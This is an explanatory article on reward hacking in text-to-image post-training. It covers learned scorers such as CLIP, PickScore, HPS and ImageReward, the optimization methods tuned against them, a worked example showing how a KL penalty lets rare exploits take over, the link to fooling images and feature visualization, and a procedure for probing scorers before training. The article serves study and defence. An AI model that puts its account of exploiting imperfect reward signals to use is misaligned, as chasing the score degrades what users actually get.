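# Reward hacking in image generation, compared with fooling images and feature visualization

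## Image generators, learned scorers and images made to please a network

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers usually train it in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from a very large, loosely filtered collection of captioned images, after which it can produce almost any kind of picture, including ugly ones. Post-training is much shorter and shifts the output toward pictures people want. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, explain that post-training is awkward because nobody can write a formula for beauty or expressive lighting, so developers optimize a measurable stand-in. The stand-in is often a second neural network, called a scorer or reward model, that takes an image, usually with its prompt,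 and returns a number.

Scorers are imperfect, and tuning a generator hard against one tends to expose its flaws. Suppose a small studio wants prettier pictures, so it tunes its image generator to raise the rating out of ten that a scorer predicts people would give. The pictures improve for a while. Then the skies turn a deeper orange and the grass turns neon, and the predicted rating keeps rising although everyone in the studio prefers last week's pictures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of this drift, over-saturated colour in a generator they tuned against a different scorer, HPS, which models human preferences.

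### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that in both, a fixed process gradually corrupts an image into noise, and a network is trained to reverse it. The network in effect learns a velocity field, a rule for which way a partly noisy image should move at each moment. Recent image and video models increasingly use a training method called flow matching. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) attributes this to faster training and stable convergence.

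Flow matching is short enough to write out, and *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) does so. Take a real image $x$ and an image $\epsilon$ of pure Gaussian noise, and blend them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t=0$ the blend is all noise and at $t=1$ it is the clean picture. In between it moves along a straight line with constant velocity $x-\epsilon$. The network $v_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives the blend, the time $t$ and (in a text-to-image model) the prompt $c$, and training minimizes its squared error in predicting that velocity:

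$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x - \epsilon) \big\|^2 .$$

Many pairs of image and noise could have produced the same blend, so the best possible prediction is an average of all the velocities that fit. When the blend is mostly noise, this average determines only the image's broad layout. Detail appears later, as fewer images remain compatible with the blend.

To make a new picture, the sampler draws noise and takes small steps, each time adding $\Delta t \cdot v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ to the current image. McAllister and colleagues use 40 steps. With the weights and prompt fixed, the starting noise determines the picture, because nothing after the first draw is random. Other samplers add a little new noise at every step, which matters for reinforcement learning, discussed below. Many generators do this in a compressed space and then decode the result into pixels. Autoregressive generators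 instead produce an image piece by piece, as a language model produces text, but the same scorers can rate their images.

McAllister and colleagues point out that a single velocity field, determined by the training images, minimizes the pre-training loss, so every pre-training update pulls the output back towards those images. Post-training against a scorer lacks this pull, so any aspect of the picture that doesn't affect the score can drift. For example, nothing in the studio's new objective ties its colours to those of photographs. To limit drift, post-training usually anchors the generator to the reference model, which is the generator before any tuning against a scorer.

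### The families of scorer

Most developers build a scorer from a backbone, a large network that already converts images (and usually text) into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content. They adapt the backbone or add a small part on top.

The oldest backbone still in wide use is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Given a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) turned this similarity into a score, $2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),0)$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is the text embedding, $\mathbf{v}$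 is the image embedding, and the factor 2.5 stretches typical values to fill the range from 0 to 1. The score was designed to grade captions for a given image, but developers of image generators hold the text fixed and grade images instead. CLIP was trained only to match images with text, so a high similarity is evidence that the image fits the text but only weak evidence that the image is good.

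Aesthetic predictors estimate how much people will like an image. The best known comes from LAION, a group that publishes open image datasets. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-AESTHETICS*, describes models trained to predict people's answers to "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The second version is a linear function of the image's CLIP embedding. Schuhmann also tried deeper networks, some with slightly lower error, but kept the linear model because its rankings looked best to the team. Its score therefore depends on a single direction in CLIP's embedding space and ignores the prompt, so a picture of a sunset can score highly even when the user asked for a bicycle.

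For that reason developers often pair the predictor with CLIP. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026), which scores images made from rewritten prompts, uses the product

$$R = e^{\Delta a}\cdot \mathrm{CLIP}(c,y)\cdot \mathbb{I}[\mathrm{CLIP}(c,y) > \phi],$$

where $\Delta a$ is the gain in aesthetic score over an image made from the original prompt $c$. The last factor sets the reward to zero if the similarity of image $y$ to the prompt falls below a threshold $\phi$.

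*The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026) reports that LAION's predictor was also used to select training data for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, and that researchers often use it to judge generated images. So the same model may have filtered a generator's training data, served as its optimization target and scored its output. Newer aesthetic scorers are built on larger models. The one in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) starts from an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input.

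Preference models learn from comparisons between images made for the same prompt. The standard assumption is that the probability of a person preferring image $x_1$ to $x_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores,

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}},$$

and training adjusts the scorer until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The main models differ in whom they asked and what they built on.

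- PickScore: Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, ran a web app where people typed their own prompts and chose between two images or declared a tie. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the choices. The score is the inner product of the text and image embeddings, times a learned constant.
- HPSv2: Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, also fine-tuned CLIP, on rankings by hired annotators without special training in art. The annotators had to trade off fit to the prompt against visual appeal when the two conflicted.
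- ImageReward: Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rate images for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then rank between four and nine images per prompt. Its backbone is BLIP, another image-and-text network. Cross-attention mixes the text and image features before a small network computes the score, whereas in CLIP the two meet only in the final inner product.
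- HPSv3: Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, dropped both CLIP and BLIP, whose features they considered too limited, for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL. They added high-quality photographs to the comparisons, and the model predicts a mean and a spread for each score, to allow for annotators who disagree.

Because learned scorers are trained on comparisons, only the differences between their scores matter. The zero point is arbitrary, and a half-point gain on one scorer can't be compared with a half-point gain on another. The annotators also compared only pictures from ordinary generators and cameras. They never saw anything like the neon meadow that a thousand steps of tuning would produce, so the score for such an image is an extrapolation.

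Object detectors check an image's contents rather than its aesthetic quality. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", a detector such as Grounding DINO, which Hong and colleagues use as a reward, can check for the two objects and compare their positions.

The last family consists of vision-language models that answer questions about the image. Some methods use several questions derived from the prompt. Others, such as VQAScore, use one and take the probability the model gives to a particular answer, which provides a graded score rather than just a yes or no. The question does not have to be about the prompt. For one of their scorers, Hong and colleagues ask the model whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

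| Scorer | Backbone | What it learned from | Role of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | Web images and captions | Compared with the image |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | Ratings from 1 to 10 | None |
| PickScore | CLIP | Choices by app users | Compared with the image |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | Rankings by hired annotators | Compared with the image |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Ratings and rankings by hired annotators | Mixed with image features |
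| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | Comparisons, photographs included | Read together with the image |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | Object detection | Supplies the objects to find |
| VQAScore | Vision-language model | Question answering about images | Turned into a question |

The backbone column helps in choosing a held-out scorer, which is used to check a tuned generator's images and never used as a target. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) notes that the LAION predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 share a CLIP visual backbone, while ImageReward uses BLIP. If the studio's neon grass scores well because of a quirk in CLIP's image encoder, PickScore may well have the same quirk, and a high score from PickScore would then be little evidence that the images are good. ImageReward is probably a more independent check, though people with similar tastes may have labelled the data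 for both scorers. The same caution applies to an ensemble, which combines several scorers' outputs into one target.

### Ways to optimize against a scorer

The simplest method is best-of-$n$ selection. The studio generates $n$ images from different starting noises, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues do this with PickScore, and they also vary the prompt with stock phrases such as "award-winning". Ma and colleagues repeat the selection over several rounds, choosing first among generators and then among images. The selected image is always one that an untuned generator could have produced, which limits how strange it can be. Reward hacking is still possible, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat best-of-$n$ selection like any other optimization of an imperfect proxy.

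Random draws are a slow way to find good noise. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, search for it with gradients. They compute how the score would change with each component of the noise, move the noise a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeat:

$$\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon + \eta\,\nabla_{\epsilon}\Big[K(\epsilon) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i\big(G(\epsilon,c),c\big)\Big].$$

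Here $G$ is the frozen generator, $\eta$ is the step size, and the $\lambda_i$ are the weights of several scorers $r_i$. The term $K$ keeps the length of the noise vector close to that of a random draw. The method relies on generators that produce an image in one step, because gradients passed back through dozens of steps tend to explode or vanish. Eyring and colleagues stop after at most 50 updates and do not seek the true optimum, because they want to avoid "adversarial samples that exploit the reward models".

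A third option is to steer the image while it is forming, which Lai and colleagues call guidance. The sampler adds a term to the velocity field that bends the path towards whatever the user wants. With a scorer, this term can be the gradient of the score. But scorers are trained on finished pictures, and a half-noisy blend is unlike any of them. A common remedy is to score the network's current estimate of the finished picture, which for the flow model above is $x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$.

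All three methods use extra computation for every picture and leave the generator's weights unchanged. Changing the weights instead adds no computation per picture once tuning is done, but an exploit learned on the tuning prompts can appear on any later prompt.

If the scorer is differentiable, its gradient can pass through the image into the generator. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, runs the sampler without gradients up to a randomly chosen late step and predicts the finished image from there. It then scores that prediction and adjusts the weights that produced it. The step must be late because scores of early predictions carry little information about the final image. ReFL also keeps some of the ordinary pre-training loss to slow overfitting. DRaFT, a related method, passes the gradient through a sequence of final steps. Both methods update the generator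 using information about how each pixel should change to raise the score.

Reinforcement learning uses the score alone. The method called DDPO treats each step of a noisy sampler as an action and makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO carry this over to flow models. For one prompt they generate a group of images and convert each score into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

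then shift the velocity field towards the random nudges that occurred on the way to above-average images and away from those that led to below-average ones. McAllister and colleagues propose a variant that compares two images grown from the same starting noise and moves the generator along the difference between them, weighted by the difference in score. Since none of these methods needs a gradient from the scorer, they also work with an object count or a human being pressing a button.

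### Adversarial examples, fooling images and feature visualization

Researchers were searching for images that raise a network's output years before anyone tuned a text-to-image generator to produce them. Discussions of scorers often mention three kinds of image from that earlier work.

An adversarial example is an ordinary input changed slightly so that a network's output changes greatly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph.

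A fooling image is one that a network scores with high confidence but that people find unrecognisable or unrelated to the label. It does not have to start from a photograph. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune introduced the idea in 2014 with patterns that classifiers confidently labelled as familiar objects.

Feature visualization means making an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, to see what that part responds to. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed the basic method in 2009, which is to hold the network's weights fixed and adjust the input image by gradient ascent. On its own, this method often produces noisy, illegible patterns, so users add an image prior, which is anything that steers the search towards natural-looking images, such as a penalty on noise, a restricted way of building the image, or a generator.

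### Exploits, reward hacking and overoptimization

An exploit is an image property that raises the score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. Whether a property is an exploit depends on the request. Saturated colour may suit a poster of tropical fish but is an exploit in the studio's fog scenes.

Reward hacking is gaining score through exploits. Many papers also include worse images in the definition. For example, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the term when scores increase while people judge the images to be worse. Wang and colleagues treat "reward overoptimization" as a synonym or near-synonym, and connect both to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

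Overoptimization is the stage of tuning at which the score still rises while real quality falls. Reward hacking can begin earlier. In the studio's first week, composition improves and colours grow a little too strong. Some of the gain in score already comes from an exploit, so reward hacking has begun, but the pictures are better on balance. Overoptimization starts later, when composition has stopped improving and the colours keep getting stronger. The score curve alone does not show when this happens, because the score rises both before and after that point.

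The most common brake is a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the tuned generator's output distribution moves away from the reference model's. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $\pi$ lies from another. Instead of the score $r$ alone, the developer maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,c)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

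where $\pi$ is the tuned generator's distribution of images for the prompt and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's. A large $\beta$ keeps the studio's grass its old green and gives up much of the possible improvement in composition. With $\beta$ near zero the scorer has the last word on both.

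## The shared optimization problem and where the likeness ends

The penalized objective for tuning a generator has an older relative. Ask for one image $x$ instead of a distribution of images, and the problem becomes

$$\max_x\; \big[\,\mathrm{score}(x) + \lambda \log p(x)\,\big].$$

The score can be any number a network outputs, such as a classifier's confidence or a PickScore rating. The function $p(x)$ models how likely an image is. Its logarithm is very negative for bizarre images, so the second term penalizes them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

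With $\lambda = 0$, the search optimises only the score and tends to end in a fooling image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched this way and suggested that the missing term explained the fooling images they found. A classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$, by dividing the space of all possible images among its labels, including vast regions far from any photograph. A model that also learned $p(x)$ could assign a fooling image a low probability and discount the classifier's confidence. They could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to varied photographs.

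Feature visualization uses a positive $\lambda$ and some choice of $p$. The simplest choice is a Gaussian centred on the average training image, which pulls the image slightly towards that average at every step. Blurring or jittering the image between steps has a similar effect, though nobody writes down the $p$ it implies. In tuning with a KL penalty, the reference model replaces $p$ and $\beta$ replaces $\lambda$. The penalty is larger for images with neon grass because the studio's untuned generator seldom makes them.

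### Plug and Play Generative Networks

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wrote the older methods as special cases of one formula. They start from the joint probability $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, in which one factor asks whether the image looks real and the other whether it shows the chosen class $y_c$. The search then repeats the step

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(y_c\mid x) + \epsilon_3 z.$$

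The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards a generic picture, and the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards one that the classifier labels $y_c$. The last term adds Gaussian noise $z$ for variety. Setting $(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2,\epsilon_3)$ to $(0,1,0)$ gives fooling images, and setting it to $(\lambda,1,0)$ with a Gaussian $p$ gives early feature visualization. The ratio $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$ corresponds to $\lambda$.

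The formula includes the gradient of $\log p(x)$, which nobody can compute directly for photographs. Nguyen and colleagues estimated it with a denoising autoencoder, a network $R$ trained to remove Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ from its input. When the noise is small, $(R(x)-x)/\sigma^2$ approximates the gradient, because removing noise moves an image towards more likely images. Diffusion models rely on the same fact. This prior worked poorly on pixels and the search was slow, so they instead searched over the input code of a separate generator, which turns lists of features into realistic images.

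With a generator and only a Gaussian prior on its code, the search kept producing much the same picture. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it produced close-ups of a single plant against a green background, very like the training photographs that activated the classifier most strongly. A learned prior on the code made the images much more varied, closer to the range in real photographs of the class.

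The weights in the best version were $(10^{-5}, 1, 10^{-17})$, so the classifier counted about a hundred thousand times as much as the prior, up to a constant folded into $\epsilon_1$. The joint probability calls for equal weights, under which a fooling image could gain little from the classifier. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, a perfect fooling image would get at most twice the boost of a real cardoon that the classifier recognises with probability one half. The much larger classifier weight removes this limit, so keeping the images recognisable depends on the generator.

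The generator kept images recognisable when the scorer was a classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the same generator but replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, some of the images scored highly for the requested caption but were unrecognisable to people. They suspected, among other causes, that the captioning network was easy to fool. A prior that works against one scorer can therefore fail against another, and a studio that changes scorers should not assume that its existing penalty is still strong enough.

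### What the KL penalty makes optimal

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt and write the objective as a single average over the tuned generator's images:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right].$$

Now define a candidate distribution

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

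where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z$. Put this into $J$ and the $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible $\pi$ is $p^*$. This is called a tilted distribution, and it is formed by multiplying each image's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

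If the score is a classifier's $\log p(y_c\mid x)$ and $\beta=1$, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule, $p(x)\,p(y_c\mid x)/p(y_c)$. Plug and Play Generative Networks would sample from this distribution with equal weights on the prior and the classifier and the right amount of noise.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, conclude from the formula that ideal tuning only reweights images the reference model can already make, since a probability of zero stays zero however large the score. They add that practical tuning of flow models often drops the constraint, and they prove conditions under which an update then leaves the set of images the reference model produces. Even with the constraint, ideal tuning rules out very few images, because a smooth flow that starts from Gaussian noise gives some tiny density to practically any image. The outcome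 therefore depends on how rare the exploits are under the reference model.

### A rare exploit, worked through

Suppose the studio's untuned generator makes three kinds of image for a meadow prompt. Ordinary images make up 89.9% of the output and have a score and true quality of 0. Vivid images make up 10% and have a score and true quality of 1. The remaining 0.1% are artifact images with neon grass, which the scorer rates at 5 and people rate at −3.

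Take $\beta = 1$. The multipliers $e^{r/\beta}$ are 1 for ordinary images, 2.718 for vivid ones and 148.4 for artifacts, so the new weights are 0.899, 0.272 and 0.148. They add up to 1.319, and artifacts now make up $0.148/1.319$, or 11.2%, of the output. The same calculation for other values of $\beta$ gives:

| | Ordinary | Vivid | Artifact | Mean score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
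| Untuned | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 83.5% | 15.3% | 1.1% | 0.210 | 0.119 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 68.1% | 20.6% | 11.2% | 0.769 | −0.131 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 4.685 | −2.761 |

A weak tilt improves mean quality because it mostly turns ordinary images into vivid ones. Mean quality peaks at about 0.121 near $\beta = 2.3$. As the tilt strengthens, quality falls back to the untuned level near $\beta = 1.5$ and reaches zero near $\beta = 1.14$, where artifacts still make up less than 7% of the output. The mean score rises throughout.

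When does the exploit take over? Let $q_o$ and $q_e$ be the reference shares of ordinary images and of the exploit, and let $\Delta r$ be the exploit's advantage in score. In the tilted distribution the exploit outnumbers ordinary images when $q_e\,e^{\Delta r/\beta} > q_o$, that is, when

$$\frac{\Delta r}{\beta} > \ln\frac{q_o}{q_e}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $\ln 899 \approx 6.8$, so the takeover happens at $\beta \approx 5/6.8 \approx 0.74$. An exploit ten times rarer would need to score only $2.3\beta$ points more to take over at the same $\beta$. The change is also abrupt, because halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier, which for the artifacts rises from about 148 to about 22,000.

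A little calculus explains why the score curve gives no warning. Write $s = 1/\beta$ for the strength of the tilt and $u(x)$ for true quality. Differentiating the averages under $p^*$ gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \operatorname{Var}(r), \qquad \frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[u] = \operatorname{Cov}(r,u).$$

The mean score cannot fall as the penalty weakens, because the variance of the score is never negative. Mean quality rises only while score and quality have a positive covariance among the images the tilted generator currently makes. Overoptimization starts when that covariance turns negative.

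In the example, score and quality have a correlation of 0.70 across the untuned generator's pictures. This would look respectable in a benchmark, because artifacts are too rare in those pictures to lower it much. The covariance between score and quality is least likely to be negative before tuning, so a studio that has checked its scorer only on the untuned generator's pictures has to repeat the check on the tuned generator's.

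The meadow example also helps to explain a result in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026). Runs with and without a KL penalty showed similar hacking once they had reached similar scores, and the penalty mainly changed how long this took. Such similarity is almost unavoidable if only exploits earn very high scores. In the meadow example, a mean score of 4.685 requires at least 92% artifacts, whatever method produced it. The penalty can make the generator stop at a lower score, but it can't reduce the share of artifacts that a given score requires.

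### One image or a whole generator

The formulas are closer than the practices. Taking the logarithm of $p^*$ gives

$$\log p^*(x) = \frac{r(x) + \beta\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{\beta} - \log Z,$$

which is the single-image objective divided by $\beta$, minus a constant. A search for one image looks for the highest point of this surface. A tuned generator is supposed to produce every image in proportion to its probability, including the many that are merely good.

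The most probable image under a Gaussian prior is the average training image, a greyish blur, so a strong Gaussian prior pulls a feature visualization towards a bland image. A strong KL penalty, by contrast, keeps the studio's model producing the reference model's full range of meadows.

A fooling search also optimizes only one image, so it can fit a pattern to that image pixel by pixel, whereas a tuned generator uses the same weights for every prompt. A change that raises the score of one meadow but not the next gains little on average, but stronger colour can raise the scores of meadows, portraits and teapots alike. Tuning therefore probably favours simple exploits that work for almost any prompt. This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' observation that generators tuned on human-preference scorers collapsed to recurring styles, colours and visual templates.

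The starting points differ as well. In the fooling-image experiments, evolution began with random pixels or very simple patterns, and gradient ascent began at the average ImageNet image plus a little noise. Neither start resembled a real object. A text-to-image generator already produces competent pictures, and training moves it away from them in small steps. Even with $\lambda$ set to zero, a short run therefore stays fairly close to the reference model and does not immediately turn the generator into a source of fooling images. The formula for $p^*$ does not capture this, because it describes only the end of training.

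### Whether gradient access is what matters

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) proposed that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning is because they pass the scorer's gradient back into the generator. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 2 against ImageReward on about 1.5 million user prompts, using their own reinforcement learning method and reimplementations of four other methods. Human raters then compared the results on 400 prompts, with five raters for each pair of images.

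ReFL reached the highest ImageReward score on user prompts, 1.29 against 0.85 for reinforcement learning, but people preferred the reinforcement-learning images. ReFL and DRaFT images often had too much detail and fine-grained noise. ReFL's result is weak evidence about the effect of using gradients, because ReFL also raised the ImageReward score much further. DRaFT is better evidence because its score of 0.82 was close to that of reinforcement learning, yet people ranked its images lower. Its LAION aesthetic score also fell to 5.65 from the untuned model's 5.78, while reinforcement learning raised it to 5.92.

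Even so, the methods in the experiment differed in more than their use of the scorer's gradient. The reinforcement learning method clips its updates to keep each step small. It also includes continued training on ordinary captioned images, which Zhang and colleagues added to prevent overoptimization. RAFT, another of the methods, uses no scorer gradient and trains the generator on its own highest-scoring images. It came last in the human ranking, though that was because its training diverged.

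Fooling images can be made without gradients. Nguyen and colleagues made most of theirs with an evolutionary algorithm, which changed images at random and kept any that raised the network's confidence for some class. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced unrecognisable images for every digit that a network trained on handwritten digits classified with 99.99% confidence.

A classifier trained on photographs was harder to fool. When evolution changed individual pixels, median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99%. When it instead changed a small network that draws regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. Neither version used gradients, so the difference came from the kind of image that random changes could produce.

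Reinforcement learning also finds exploits from scores alone. Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, without passing any scorer's gradient into it, and the metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Tuning with HPS produced the over-saturated colours, while tuning with an object detector or a prompt-matching scorer produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects.

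*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) makes a newer argument for avoiding gradients. Its method searches for a better starting noise and leaves the generator's weights alone. The paper shows images from DNO, an earlier gradient-based method, whose PickScore rises over 30 steps while the texture degrades. The new method evolves only the coarse structure of the noise, and its images also did well on scorers it had not optimized. But the four DNO examples end with PickScores between 25.1 and 26.8, while the evolutionary method averaged about 24.0 on the same generator, SDXL. The prompts may differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the gradient search reached higher scores. An evolutionary search given enough time to reach 26 might not produce such clean images.

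*Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues instead that reward hacking arises when training sends the same reward signal to every denoising step, although early steps settle the layout and late ones the detail. This may well worsen reward hacking in diffusion models, but it cannot be the whole cause, since Janus-Pro has no denoising steps and also showed reward hacking.

Gradients probably affect both how fast a search finds exploits and which ones it finds. A gradient gives the direction in which to change every pixel, so following it can build up a fine pattern that no random draw would contain. A method that uses only scores can only select among differences already present in its samples, such as colour, framing and the amount of background. In the fooling-image experiments, pixel evolution, pattern evolution and gradient ascent each produced a visibly different kind of image from the same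 sort of network. A studio that switches from DRaFT to reinforcement learning should therefore expect less grain but should still check the colours in its images.

### Is reward hacking an adversarial attack?

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) compares reward hacking to the tiny perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel a photograph. A scorer is the same kind of network as a classifier, so its output should also rise steeply in some directions that have nothing to do with quality. A method that follows the scorer's gradient moves in those directions. On this view, the tuned generator has learned to build the perturbation into its pictures.

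They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT against HPSv2 and measured how steeply the score fell around the generated images. The steeper the fall, the lower the images' PickScore and ImageReward tended to be (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). This matches the theory's prediction, but many things change together during training, so the steepness could be a by-product of the same changes that lower quality. Ye and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from how the images look, and describe those that DNO produces as essentially adversarial examples against the reward model.

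The main objection is that a true adversarial example looks like the picture it came from, while overoptimized images look worse. If a generator learned to add an invisible pattern to every image, the score would rise and the pictures would look as good as before. That would be reward hacking, but a fairly harmless kind. Ye and colleagues run into this difficulty when they attribute the high scores to "imperceptible high-frequency artifacts" but also report that the images visibly collapse. By that point, any noise that started out hidden has become visible.

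Anyone can see and name many exploits, such as the over-saturated colours and bare scenes in Hong and colleagues' images. When Liang and colleagues tuned a generator only on GenEval, an automatic test of whether the requested objects are present and correctly arranged, the backgrounds became simpler or disappeared. The requested objects were still there, so GenEval scored what it measures correctly. Over-saturation has a similar explanation. People like vivid colour up to a point, and a scorer trained on human comparisons extrapolates that preference beyond the range of those comparisons.

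*GARDO* (2025) uses the term "adversarial solutions" broadly, for both extreme saturation and visual noise. Research on language models distinguishes more clearly between similar cases. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) argues that reward hacking mostly exploits superficial features of meaningful text. It treats inputs outside meaningful language as a separate weakness.

Some damage fits neither description. Hong and colleagues found distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs in their images with every scorer they tried. They also tested the scorers on pairs of images, one clean and one with such artifacts, and HPS preferred the clean image in 108 of 202 pairs, which is close to chance. An extra arm apparently doesn't change the HPS score much, so the generator may not be exploiting anything here. Tuning may have changed the weights for other reasons, and the scorer does nothing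 to stop anatomy from getting worse.

The term "adversarial attack" fits the fine noise that gradient methods produce, but it is a poor description of neon grass or missing backgrounds. The remedies also differ. Smoothing the scorer's response to tiny changes should help against the noise, but a scorer that gives orange skies high scores will still do so after smoothing. A quick way to check a suspicious image is to shrink it to well below the scorer's input size, enlarge it again and rescore it, doing the same to an untuned image for comparison. Neon grass would keep nearly all of its score, so if most of the gain disappears, it depended on fine detail.

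## Testing a scorer with fooling images before training on it

A scorer can agree well with people on ordinary pictures and still have exploits, like the rare artifact images in the meadow example. Before tuning, a studio can look for some of these exploits by searching for single images that score higher than they deserve. The procedure has four steps.

1. Score good real images. For each of a few dozen prompts, collect pictures that people already agree are excellent and record the full range of their scores. Score some mismatched pictures, a blank canvas and random noise as well.
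2. Search for an image that beats the best real one. Write down how many images the search scored along the way.
3. Show the winners to people who cannot see the scores, mixed in with real pictures. Ask what each image shows, and whether it is better than the real picture it outscored.
4. Repeat with other kinds of search and other starting images, because each finds different faults.

The first step matters most for preference models, because their zero point is arbitrary. The studio can't tell whether a PickScore of 24 is good until it knows what excellent meadow photographs score. The third step includes a question about quality because everyone recognises a neon meadow as a meadow, so the image would pass a test that asked only whether people could tell what it showed.

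### The searches of 2014

Nguyen and colleagues ran their searches mainly against AlexNet, a classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. As a baseline, they measured the network's confidence on 50,000 real photographs. The median was 60.3% overall and 86.7% for the photographs it labelled correctly.

Their evolutionary algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images at random, mutates it and scores the result for all 1,000 classes. The mutated image replaces the current best in every class where it scores higher. The researchers ran the algorithm with two encodings, or ways of storing an image so that it can be mutated.

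The pixel encoding stores three colour numbers for each of 256 × 256 pixels, all random at the start. Each number starts with a one-in-ten chance of changing, which halves every 1,000 generations. The results look like television static. After 20,000 generations, the search reached a median of 21.59%, far below the baseline.

The other encoding, the small network that draws regular patterns, is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). It takes a pixel's coordinates and returns the pixel's colour. Passing the vertical coordinate through a sine function makes the picture repeat from top to bottom, and passing the horizontal coordinate through a Gaussian function makes the left side mirror the right. A single mutation can therefore change the whole image. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the CPPN images is 88.11%, about the same as for photographs it labels correctly.

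CPPNs can draw recognisable objects. Visitors to a website called PicBreeder had already bred some by repeatedly choosing the images they liked, and AlexNet's top label for these was often related to the name the breeder had given. The search selected only for the score, so it didn't favour recognisable pictures over patterns that scored just as well.

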